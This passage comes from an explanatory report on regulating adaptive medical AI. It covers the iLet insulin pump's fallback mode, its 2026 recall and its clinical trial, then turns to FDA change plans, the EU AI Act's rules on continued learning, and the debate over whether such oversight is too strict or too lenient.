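The mode works as a fallback, but it is less independent than the robots' backup controllers. It uses past requirements, so it presumably inherits any error in what the pump has learned about them, and it has fewer readings for detecting that error.

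A fault in ordinary software made this fallback a hazard. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a problem with two software versions when used with one model of glucose sensor. Readings could arrive late, and the pump then switched to dosing without the sensor. It still gave background and meal insulin, but it corrected high glucose or cut insulin for low glucose only if the wearer entered a reading. The recall covered 1,080 pumps, and the FDA gave the cause as "software change control".

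The record doesn't attribute the fault to the pump's learning. Beta Bionics asked customers to install a newer version through a phone app rather than roll back to an older one. A rollback would have been harder to get right because the pump learns. Older software might fix the sensor connection, but the wearer's learned settings would have to carry over, or the pump would have to start learning again from the wearer's body weight.

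### The randomised trial

Beta Bionics tested the iLet for 13 weeks on 275 adults and 165 children or teenagers with type 1 diabetes at 16 US sites. The researchers assigned adults in a 2:2:1 ratio to the iLet with one of two standard insulins, the iLet with a faster insulin called Fiasp, or their usual care. They assigned children and teenagers in a 2:1 ratio to the iLet with a standard insulin or usual care. If they met these ratios exactly, the main comparison had 220 people on the iLet and 110 on usual care.

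People in the usual-care group kept their own pumps or injections, and all of them wore a glucose sensor. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. The researchers also recorded how long glucose stayed below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level.

HbA1c ended about 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet than with usual care, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report. Among adults using standard insulins with the iLet, 43% lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.5 points, compared with 17% in usual care. The company concludes in its summary that the iLet was safe compared with usual care. Two people using it developed diabetic ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed.

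*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a later meta-analysis, found reductions of 0.5 to 0.6 points across four studies, with minimal increases in low glucose or other harm. All four lasted 13 weeks and compared the iLet with similar usual care. Some are probably analyses of different groups from the same trial, so they add less independent evidence than four separate trials would.

The trial is much stronger evidence than a replay of recorded data, because the pump's doses affected real people and the pump then learned from the results. But it tested the whole device, so it can't isolate the effect of learning. At the start, only 31% of participants used a system that adjusted insulin automatically, so many people on the iLet gained automation as well as learning. The researchers could have separated the two by letting the pumps learn for a few weeks, freezing the settings in half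 of them and comparing the groups.

Thirteen weeks is also a short test of what the company calls "lifelong adaptive learning". A year includes illnesses, holidays and changes in exercise, and a teenager's insulin needs can change considerably in that time. The trial provides little evidence on whether a pump that has adapted to one set of conditions readapts well when earlier conditions return.

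### How the FDA authorised the learning

The FDA cleared the iLet's learning as part of the original device in May 2023. The company's summary for that clearance already described software that adapts continually to each wearer. The FDA cleared a further version of the dosing software that September, and the database entry for that version, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023), is marked "No" for whether the clearance included a change plan.

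The guidance includes automatic learning in its scope, but a plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA most likely treats the pump's changing settings as part of how the device normally works, and would treat a change to the learning rule as a modification.

Later submissions fit this reading. In April 2026 the FDA cleared a change plan for the iLet pump that covers only which insulins the pump can use. Once the company completes the tests in the plan, it can add an insulin to the label without a new submission. A colour screen and a button to pause insulin went through ordinary review in the same application.

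Beta Bionics also filed a full submission for a new dosing algorithm, as it announced in September (Beta Bionics, 2026). The FDA had cleared the algorithm by 3 December, according to RTTNews' *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (2026). *Beta Bionics wins FDA clearance for 3D Intelligence algorithm* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing, lists three modes, one with "enhanced learning", and says the design draws on data from more than 40,000 users.

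Each pump therefore adapts to its wearer within minutes or days, without review. The company learns from all its users over years and returns to the FDA before changing the algorithm.

The company's 2023 summary omits much of what an outside engineer would need to judge the faster kind. It doesn't state the learning rule, how quickly old data lose their influence, how far the settings can move in a week, or whether the pump can restore earlier settings after a bad period. It also leaves out the trial's HbA1c figures. The FDA may have seen all of this in the full application, but patients and independent researchers can't check it from the summary.

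### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The article requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

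An insulin pump has this general kind of loop. To address it, a developer could leave out readings taken just after a treatment for low glucose, or limit how much one unusual week can change a dose. The article sets the goal but doesn't prescribe a method.

Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is a formal check that the system meets the law's requirements. For systems that keep learning, the article exempts changes that the developer defined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. This exemption serves much the same purpose as the FDA's plans.

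*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A developer might write that the model will retrain on new data and always detect at least 90% of cases. An assessor might accept this or ask for the data sources, the learning rate and the results for each group of patients. The EU's separate law on medical devices also has no direct counterpart to the Act's idea of a substantial modification, so a company may have to judge the same update under two tests.

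The paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed reference point for filling this gap. A company could probably reuse much of its American protocol, but it shouldn't assume that a plan the FDA has accepted will satisfy a European assessor. Conversely, in an assessment under Article 15(4), the company would have to examine feedback loops even if its planned changes were small.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

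### Too strict or too lenient?

Critics who find the plans too restrictive mainly object that a company has to foresee the changes it will need. Developers often learn what a model needs only after hospitals start to use it. If a company planned to retrain on new patients but finds that a new type of scanner causes most of the errors, the plan may not cover the fix, in which case the company faces the delay that the plan was supposed to avoid.

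*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, supports change plans and warns that regulation could delay useful improvements to surgical AI if the plans aren't well designed. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are as yet unidentified barriers, but neither paper argues for dropping the tests.

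In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Institute paper, Coleman (2025) argues for extra monitoring after sale only for AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, with ordinary safety procedures for the rest. An adaptive insulin pump would be a strong candidate, while software that measures a bone on an X-ray might need no extra monitoring.

A change plan can still allow bio-creep if it compares each version only with the previous one. The FDA's rule on comparing with the original version applies when a company submits another device, which may be years later or never.

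There may also be little evidence for the original device. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The association warns about clinical testing in general and doesn't mention change plans. But if the first version had little testing on patients, requiring later versions to be no worse gives limited reassurance.

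The tests in a plan also take place before an update is released, so they can't by themselves detect data drift that begins a month later. *From Bench to Bedside*, a law article that argues for regulating medical AI throughout its life, notes that separate FDA draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring for such drift.

The two complaints mostly concern different parts of a plan. Companies that want more freedom need a broader description of modifications, and critics worried about gradual decline want a stricter protocol. The FDA could allow a wider range of retraining if companies test the retrained model against the original version, on new patients and for each important subgroup. For a device like the iLet, which adapts to each wearer without anyone testing the result before use, it could also require a record of how each wearer's settings have changed. A doctor could then see a steady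 rise in the breakfast dose and ask about the holiday.
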